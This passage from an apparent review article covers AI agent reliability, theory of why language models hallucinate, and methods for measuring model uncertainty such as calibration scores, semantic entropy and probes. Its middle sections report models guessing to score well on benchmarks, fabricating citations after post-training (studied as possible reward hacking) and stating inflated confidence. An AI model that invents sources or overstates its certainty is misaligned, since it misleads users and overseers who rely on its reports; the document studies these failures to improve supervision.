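The results on confidence matter most for supervision. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. On GAIA tasks, users of the newer agents would get a more accurate idea of how often the agents fail, but not a better idea of which tasks to check.

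The GAIA result is stronger evidence than the τ-bench one. GAIA has 825 attempts per agent, while τ-bench has 130 (five runs of 26 tasks). An agent that succeeds on 90% of those 130 leaves only 13 failures, perhaps from three or four tasks, on which to judge its confidence. A plausible reason for discrimination to stall as models improve is that the failures a model can recognise are the easiest to train away or repair, so those that remain are more likely to be ones it can't recognise. Rabanser and colleagues did not test this explanation.

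Faulty benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. When the researchers kept only the 26 sound airline tasks from the full set, predictability improved the most, particularly calibration. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. This may explain some of the overconfidence in older studies.

The safety results support Shah and colleagues' optimism. The most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations. But a simulated airline desk offers little opportunity for disaster, so a low rate of severe violations there is weak evidence of how safely models would run a power grid.

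Overall, reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. An agent that succeeds on every run is perfectly consistent and leaves no failures to predict, so a separate notion of reliability would be redundant for it. But the agents in the study were well short of that. An agent that solves 80% of tasks is easy to supervise if it always solves the same 80%, but not if it fails at random.

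The study used one agent setup for each model on each benchmark, and a better setup might have produced steadier behaviour. The newest models it tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not cover GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Because the researchers asked agents for their confidence after the work was finished, the results don't show whether an agent would have stopped midway to ask for help, which researchers test separately.

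### The total number of errors

The number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls sharply. In the earlier example of a million decisions, heavier use cancelled out a tenfold drop in the error rate, and real growth in use can more than cancel out an improvement. If the error rate per line of code at Anthropic had halved (roughly the improvement from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.1 on the quiz questions) while output per engineer rose eightfold, each engineer's agents would now be producing four times as many errors as before.

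The number of errors that actually take effect also depends on how many people catch. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because an assistant's user reviews the output before anything happens. The effect of removing that review follows from supervision coverage and the reviewer detection rate:

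errors that take effect = outputs × error rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

If people review everything and recognise 80% of the errors, 20% get through. If they then review only 1% of the output, about 99% get through, or about five times as many. To keep the number of missed errors the same, the error rate would have to fall fivefold, or fortyfold if output had also grown eightfold.

Gemini 4 Carbon gave about a ninth as many wrong answers to the quiz questions as Gemini 3 Pro, the largest improvement in the table above. Most of that improvement came from declining to answer more often, which leaves more work for someone else.

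## Why do gaps remain, and why do models guess?

When a model lacks a fact, it may answer anyway and get it wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer a widely discussed explanation based on the two main stages of training. In *pretraining*, the model learns the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text and becomes a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and answer helpfully. The researchers argue that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the data is true, and that many errors survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing.

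### From judging statements to generating them

The goal of pretraining is to give each possible text a probability close to its real frequency. A program can avoid stating falsehoods by always outputting "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from an error-free collection, but neither method achieves that goal. Kalai and colleagues ask whether a model that comes close to this goal has to make errors.

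They compare generating text with the simpler task of judging it. A classifier sees a statement and must answer the question "Is it valid?". Half of the test statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. Any base model can do this job. If it gives a statement a probability above a threshold (one divided by the number of possible false statements), the classifier marks the statement as valid, and otherwise as an error. The base model's own error rate then has a lower limit:

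error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − calibration gap

The factor of two arises because true statements make up half of the classifier's test. Suppose 20% of the true statements in the training text fall below the threshold. The classifier wrongly marks them as errors, so its misclassification rate is 10%. A model that fits the training text well produces below-threshold statements about as often as they occur there, 20% of the time. False statements vastly outnumber true ones in that range, so nearly all the below-threshold statements it produces are false. Its error rate is therefore about 20%, twice the misclassification rate.

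The ratio of valid to false statements in the bound accounts for lucky guesses. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is below 0.3%. For a true-or-false question the ratio is 1, which makes this version of the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Keeping this gap small is a much weaker requirement than the calibration of a good weather forecaster, because it compares the two frequencies at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining normally makes the gap small. If the model generated above-threshold statements too often, scaling their probabilities down by a common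 factor would improve its fit to the text, and training should make such a simple adjustment.

The proof doesn't depend on the design of the network or on the fact that models write one word at a time.

### Birthdays and Turing's estimate

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, which Kalai and Vempala had already analysed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) give two contrasting examples in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. A model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 by applying a rule, even if it has never seen those numbers. But to know that *The Shining* came out in 1977, it has to have read the date somewhere. Its uncertainty about such a fact is epistemic.

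To estimate how many of these facts the training data leave out, Kalai and colleagues use a method Alan Turing devised for estimating the probability of events that have not yet occurred in a sample. If 20 of the 100 birthday notices in a pile are about people who appear only once, a notice taken out at random has a 20% chance of being about somebody who isn't in the other 99. A new notice is much like the one taken out, so the chance that it is about somebody new to the pile is also about 20%.

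A calibrated base model reproduces these proportions, so about 20% of its birthday statements are about people whose birthdays it has never seen. Its training data doesn't favor any of the 365 dates for these people, so its guesses will be right about once in 365 tries, and about 19.9% of all its birthday statements will be false. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

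The model could memorise the birthdays of people mentioned once and get them right. The number of such people only indicates how many others the data never mention. If a real model also fails to remember some facts that it saw once, its error rate will be higher than the bound.

The full theorem also subtracts a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. If the rate of once-seen facts is 20% and there is no calibration gap, the theorem guarantees nothing for 10,000 birthday statements, because this term exceeds 20%. It guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million statements and about 18% with 100 million. The approximate figure of 20% therefore applies to very large collections, like those developers train on.

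No proof could raise the bound much, because Kalai and Vempala describe a simple calibrated algorithm whose error rate almost exactly matches the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. The algorithm memorises every fact it has seen and picks at random among the unseen possibilities. In simulations by Miao and Kearns, which Uzunoglu and colleagues cite, changing the share of new facts in the training data changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts.

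### What the theorem does not show

The theorem applies to calibrated base models, but people mostly use post-trained models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. People rarely write down that they don't know somebody's birthday, so a system that often replies "I don't know" doesn't match the text it learned from. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but says that no model will ever be 100% accurate because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

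Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a stronger claim, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises as a proof that no language model can match a computable true answer on all inputs. By that definition, "I don't know" also counts as a mismatch unless the list of right answers allows it. For knowledge-gap failures, the difference between a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance matters, because the admission withholds help but doesn't mislead anyone.

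This theory also defines "fact" narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it. A model trained only on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

Uzunoglu and colleagues build on this point. The original proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything. In science, some unseen statements are more plausible than others. If a model's plausible conjectures are true with probability γ, then:

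discoveries per false conjecture = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

At γ = 50% the model makes one discovery for each false conjecture, and at 20% it makes one for every four. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results published after the models' training data ended. Models whose training sets had more facts that appeared only once consistently made more discoveries. So the rare facts associated with hallucination are also associated with useful new ideas, and suppressing every uncertain guess would lose some of those ideas. That is a good reason to let models guess where a laboratory test or a proof checker can separate the true guesses from the false ones, but it is little help to someone asking about drug doses.

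### Breadth against validity

A similar conflict appears in a separate line of theory that doesn't use probabilities of facts. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), an algorithm sees a growing list of examples from an unknown "language", meaning any set of strings, and must eventually produce only new strings that belong to it. This is possible for any countable list of candidate languages, even when the algorithm can never work out which candidate is correct. However, their algorithm succeeds by narrowing the set of strings it draws from, so it can miss much of the language.

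For example, suppose the language is either all multiples of 2, all multiples of 4 or all multiples of 8, and the examples so far are 8, 24 and 40. An algorithm that outputs only multiples of 8 can't be wrong, but if the language is all the even numbers, it will never produce three quarters of them. An algorithm that outputs all even numbers covers every possibility, but it will often be wrong if the language is the multiples of 8. In this case a few more examples would probably be enough to identify the language. The theorems concern collections of languages for which no number of examples is enough.

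Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas study this trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), using a strict definition of *breadth* that requires an algorithm to eventually be able to produce every unseen string of the language. Kalai and colleagues summarise both teams' results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces invalid output or suffers *mode collapse*, in which it produces only part of what is valid.

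The loss of breadth need not be extreme. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, showed that an algorithm can stay valid and still produce a set with positive density in the language, roughly a fixed fraction of it, while the output of earlier algorithms could shrink to a vanishing fraction. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows some errors and proves that for every combination of density and permitted hallucination rate, some collection of languages allows exactly that combination and nothing stricter. The tradeoff between errors and breadth therefore depends on what the model is trying to learn.

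These results describe what happens eventually, in a setting without questions or the option to say "I don't know", so they don't predict any product's error rate. But they suggest that a developer who demands fewer false statements should expect a model that covers less. Gemini 4 Carbon, which left a high share of quiz questions unanswered, is a practical example of this tradeoff.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

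Post-training could in principle teach a base model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

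Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One says when it doesn't know, so it scores 60 and makes no errors. The other always guesses, so it ranks higher on the leaderboard with a score of about 70, despite giving about 30 false answers.

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" may still score below a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues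 propose that mainstream benchmarks should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the other benchmarks. The AA-Omniscience index already subtracts points for wrong answers, but it is one of those specialised tests.

This argument about the best strategy on a test shows that training towards such scores would favour guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Other parts of post-training may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the *reward model*, a program that scores a model's answers during training and learns its standards from human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If reward models do encourage guessing, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive.

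Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive account by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% afterward. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but generally not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points across the first twelve models. Asking for a fuller answer explained only part of this effect, because a control prompt that asked for equally long answers without citations had a smaller effect.

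The results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi trained a scoring program only on surface features of citations, not on whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But Naboulsi had predicted before the experiment that the rise in fabrication would be concentrated on questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, and so to produce sources when asked for them. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to separate the two explanations.

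That kind of intervention can change behaviour. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with only 4 billion parameters can learn to calibrate its confidence as well as leading models do. It also found that more accurate leading models weren't necessarily better calibrated. Calibration can be easier for a small model. If it has learned no Māori, it can refuse every question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge each question separately. This may partly explain why the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to adjust how readily they answer according to a confidence level stated in the prompt.

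### Two objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better incentives cannot solve the problem. In their view, *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models, learn which words go together but have no representation of whether a statement is true. Such a network must always produce some continuation, so it never chooses between guessing and withholding an answer. Their remedy is an external "Licensing Oracle", which checks each claim against a structured body of knowledge and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

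The objection goes too far. "I don't know" is also a continuation, and training can make a model produce it more often, as the drop from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon suggests. This can work even if a model doesn't represent truth as people do, as long as some internal signal tends to differ between right and wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such signals exist. They also agree with much of the diagnosis, since their theorem predicts errors from pretraining under any incentive. Like the database that can't hallucinate, the Licensing Oracle works well where somebody has already assembled the relevant facts, but it can't verify claims outside its knowledge base.

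Xing, writing for The Conversation, a news site written by academics, accepts the analysis but doubts that companies will act on it, because users want confident answers to any question and checking whether an answer is certain enough takes more computing than guessing. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of both, but checking would still cost more. This objection concerns consumer chatbots, where a false answer costs the company little. A firm that lets an agent run its equipment would have more reason to pay for the extra computing.

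### What search and reasoning can fix

Developers have also tried to reduce the gaps directly, by letting models search the web or a database and by training them to work through problems step by step before answering. These methods remove some causes of error but barely affect others.

| Gap | Example | Does search help? | Does step-by-step reasoning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact that somebody has published | A birthday given in one obituary | Yes, if the search finds it | Little |
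| Event after training | A court ruling from last week | Yes, once someone has reported it | No |
| Fact nobody has written down | An engineer's unrecorded warning about a power line | No | No |
| Local circumstances or intentions | Whether a question about "phones" means mobiles or landlines | Rarely | Only by showing that a question is needed |
| Task the model handles badly | Counting the letters in a word | No | Often |
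| Distribution shift | A familiar riddle with an unfamiliar twist | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Computationally hard problem | Decrypting a message without the key | No | No |

Reasoning can help a model use knowledge it already has. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. Models process text in chunks of several letters, such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes individual letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one D.

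A model can also have the facts but fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which models took a misleading shortcut to an answer, even though separate questions showed that they had the relevant facts. A larger memory or a search engine would not necessarily prevent this.

Search can supply arbitrary facts that a model doesn't know, but only if the model searches, finds the right page and reads it correctly. Naboulsi cites an earlier study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, although they consult a database of cases before answering. Kalai and colleagues note that a failed search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because on a test with right-or-wrong grading, a model that has found nothing still scores better on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

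Even very capable systems will fail at hard computations. If an encryption method is secure, no efficient program can recover a message without the key, and a calibrated base model asked for the decrypted text will almost always get it wrong. But the difficulty is clear from the question, so a model could learn to decline all questions of this type.

An agent gets no such warning when it is missing unwritten facts or local circumstances. The grid agent's request to raise the load looks the same whether or not an engineer has told a colleague that the line is unsafe. A better search tool would find a maintenance log, but here nobody has written the information down. The agent can get it only by asking, and it has to realise that there is something to ask about.

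## How can a model's uncertainty be measured?

An agent that should stop and ask about a power line needs some sign that its information is incomplete. Researchers have looked for such signs in the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked, the differences among its answers when a question is repeated, its internal activity, and its disagreements with other models.

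The choice among these methods depends partly on access to the model. Many companies offer their leading models only through an interface that returns text without the numbers the model computed to produce it. Only a model's developer can read its internal activity, unless its weights are public and others can run it themselves.

### Scoring a confidence estimate

To judge an estimate, researchers compare it with whether each answer was right. Suppose a model gives these five answers:

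| Answer | Confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and measures how far each group's confidence is from its success rate:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

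Two of the three answers with confidence 0.9 are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.23. One of the two answers with confidence 0.6 is right, a gap of 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by that group's share of the answers, which gives 3/5 × 0.23 + 2/5 × 0.10 = 0.18.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

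There are six such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in two and ties in three, so the AUROC is 3.5 ÷ 6 = 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The squared errors in the table average 0.27. Lower is better, and a model that always stated 50% would score 0.25.

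If the model had instead stated 60% for all five answers, like the forecaster who always gave 30%, its ECE would be a perfect 0 and its Brier score would improve to 0.24, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest estimate of its confidence in an answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.45. Longer answers tend to have smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.67 here. Both measures take almost no extra computing, but they require an interface that provides the probabilities.

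The main weakness of word probabilities is that they also reflect doubt about phrasing. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without any doubt about the city. The problem is smaller when answers are very short. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared methods of measuring uncertainty, including some that sampled ten extra answers, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of 1,000 factual questions. A score taken from the first token of a single answer did best in five of the six combinations of model and question set, and was within 0.002 AUROC of the best in the sixth.

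Anyone can ask a model how confident it is. This uses a few more tokens and requires only the model's text output. But the answer may reflect a style of speaking that the model learned in training. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91% of the confidence figures stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Stated confidence also followed the actual chance of being right more closely in the five reasoning models, where the average correlation was 0.94, than in the chat models, where it was 0.48.

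Newer models do not always state their confidence more accurately. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. On one set of questions, it gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence, and about 21 were wrong. A rule that sent every answer below 90% to a person would have missed all of these errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same set, and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

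In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning it did. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although among Google's most recent models, scored 0.367, worse than if it had stated 50% confidence every time.

The two sources of evidence can also be combined. A model that writes "95" as its confidence might have come close to writing "70". If it gave those two figures probabilities of 60% and 40%, the weighted average is 85. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) tested this averaging on the open model Qwen3-32B. Averaging improved AUROC by only about 0.01 over plain stated confidence, but the finer scale was useful for setting thresholds. A user had to reject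 28% of answers, instead of 40%, to reach 98% accuracy on the rest.

### Sampling and semantic entropy

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. They call such arbitrary wrong answers *confabulations*. Their method detects them in three steps:

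1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness that its answers can vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The third step uses the same Shannon entropy as the maintenance log example earlier, but with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits):

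semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of the answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

If nine agree and one differs:

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.09 + 0.23 = 0.33 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten that all differ in meaning give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30. This version only counts answers, so it works with any model that returns text. The main version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and the two performed similarly.

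Across 30 combinations of open models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy, which ignores meaning. Another method, which uses the probability the model gives to "True" when asked to judge its own answer, averaged 0.698. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which were current in 2023.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups, so it indicated uncertainty where there was none.

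The larger drawback is the amount of computation. Each question needs ten extra answers, and if all ten differ, the second model has to make up to 90 comparisons (45 pairs in both directions). *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes using Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling by training a small classifier to predict the entropy from the model's internal activity.

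### Reading the model's internal activity

While a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, the *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. To build one, researchers record hidden states for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight for every number in the list. For a new answer, the probe calculates:

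probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main computation is a single dot product of w and h. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that run before the model starts its answer from those that run afterwards. The earlier warning is more useful to an agent, because the agent could look something up before committing to an answer.

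Users of a commercial model can't see its hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gets around this by running the finished answer through a separate open model and applying the probe to that model's hidden states. The probe takes less than half a millisecond, so nearly all the time is spent running the second model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that may be part of what such signals consist of. The circuit is on by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal switches the circuit off and the model answers. The invented name "Michael Batkin" doesn't trigger this signal, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated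 the "known answer" signal, the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The researchers changed the signal and the behaviour followed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the circuit responds to familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the answer. It can misfire when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person, so confident errors are likely in such cases. For example, when asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people wrote. The finding also comes from short prompts to one small model, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation.

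Because probes learn from examples, they may also fail on new kinds of question, which is where a user most needs a warning. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a classifier trained on hidden states averaged an AUROC of 0.687 and did worse on question sets unlike its training data.

### Comparing several models

Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. Another model, with different training, may make a different error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore combine two measurements:

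self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a set of models

cross-model term = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose a model always answers "1912". Of four other models, one always gives the same answer and three always give other years. If similarity is 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise, the model's self-disagreement is 0 and the cross-model term is 1 − ¼ = 0.75, so its total uncertainty is 0.75.

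Both approaches had the same budget of ten answers, either ten from one model or two from each of five. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gain was largest, at 0.15, on questions that combine several facts. Among the 5% of answers on which the models were most consistent, the wrong ones had a clearly higher cross-model term than the correct ones.

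The method worked worst on summarising, where models produce many different but valid summaries. It can miss errors that the models share because they learned from similar data. It also requires several models of roughly equal ability, which few firms would want to run for every question.

### How the methods compare on newer models

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only the text a model produces. It tested them on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using 500 questions from each of several question sets. The table shows average AUROC on the three sets with open-ended answers. The last column averages the three published results for GPT-5-mini.

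| Method | Answers sampled | All four models | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words, converted to a number | 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence in one answer | 1 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence spread over several candidate answers | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence in one answer, averaged | 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Stated confidence over several candidates, averaged | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
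| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Agreement of the answer with the samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Asking the model to divide its confidence among several candidates, including "none of the above", worked better than asking about one answer. Wang and Zhang suggest that this makes the model compare alternatives, and that the extra option lets it express any remaining doubt. On average, taking the mean of five samples improved every form of stated confidence. But it made little difference for GPT-5-mini, whose single reply was already better than semantic entropy. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the two were about equal, at 0.77.

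This reverses the 2024 result, in which semantic entropy clearly beat a method based on the model's judgement of its own answers. Models have probably become better at this judgement, as Farquhar and colleagues expected after seeing that method improve with model size. The comparison isn't quite fair to semantic entropy, which used ten samples in the original study and only five here. GPT-5-mini also got about 95% of one question set right, which left only about 25 errors for the methods to detect.

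Averaging can also worsen calibration. On the same set, GPT-5-mini's ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.11 when the researchers averaged five replies, because a few stray answers lowered the confidence of a model that was nearly always right.

Other studies rank the methods differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier work that reached opposite conclusions about word probabilities and stated confidence, and finds that which method does better can depend on how researchers measure it, even for the same answers. A firm that wants to use such a score would have to test it on its own tasks. Combining methods is safer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), with the largest number of samples on mathematical problems, stated confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.81, agreement among answers averaged 0.79, and the two combined reached 0.88.

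### Long answers need a score for each claim

A single uncertainty score for a page of text is of little use if nine claims are right and the tenth is invented. Comparing whole pages is also hard, because a second biography of the same person may cover their career instead of their family without contradicting the first.

Farquhar and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about a longer text by breaking the text into claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and the original model answered each question three times. For each question, they calculated the semantic entropy of the three answers and the claim, then averaged the results for each claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true. But a biography with seven claims and two questions per claim would need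 42 extra answers.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to a single claim differently. A language-inference model labels each of 25 new responses as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score is the entropy of the labels. This avoids the invented questions, but the score can mislead. If 24 of the 25 responses contradict the claim, the entropy is only 0.17 nats because the responses mostly agree with one another.

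Probes suit long answers better because they can score every token as the model writes it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. For training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each item on the web. The results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters were:

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
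|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with small adjustments to the model itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Probes trained on factual text also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of about 0.87. This is more encouraging than the 2024 result on new kinds of question. The training material mattered, since probes trained only on short answers trailed by about 0.10 AUROC on long ones. A probe trained on one model also worked nearly as well on other models' text.

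Even so, the best probe catches only about 70% of invented items at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 names, dates and citations are invented. The probe would flag 35 of them along with 95 genuine ones, so about three in four flags would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for high-stakes use. Their labelling system also makes mistakes. In a test with planted errors, it found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items. A probe for invented items can also miss a false connection between real ones, such as a genuine drug matched with the wrong disease.

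### Doubt over many steps

An agent can make dozens of decisions before anyone sees a result, but most methods estimate uncertainty for only a single answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent needs an estimate for the whole run. It describes ways to calculate one from the individual steps, by adding up their uncertainties, multiplying their probabilities of success, or using the estimate for the least certain step.

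Different ways of combining confidence across steps give very different results. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in 19 steps and 30% confident in one. The minimum is 30% and the product is about 11%, but the average is 92%, which would hide the one step that somebody should check.

Even if a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated at every step, the chance that the whole run succeeds also depends on whether the steps tend to fail together. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success and failures are independent, the run succeeds 60% of the time (0.95^10). If all the steps rest on the same assumption and fail together when it is false, the run succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it succeeds 50% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors across steps are correlated, since each step builds on the agent's earlier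 output. It also notes that agents need a running estimate of uncertainty, because a score at the end comes too late for them to change course.

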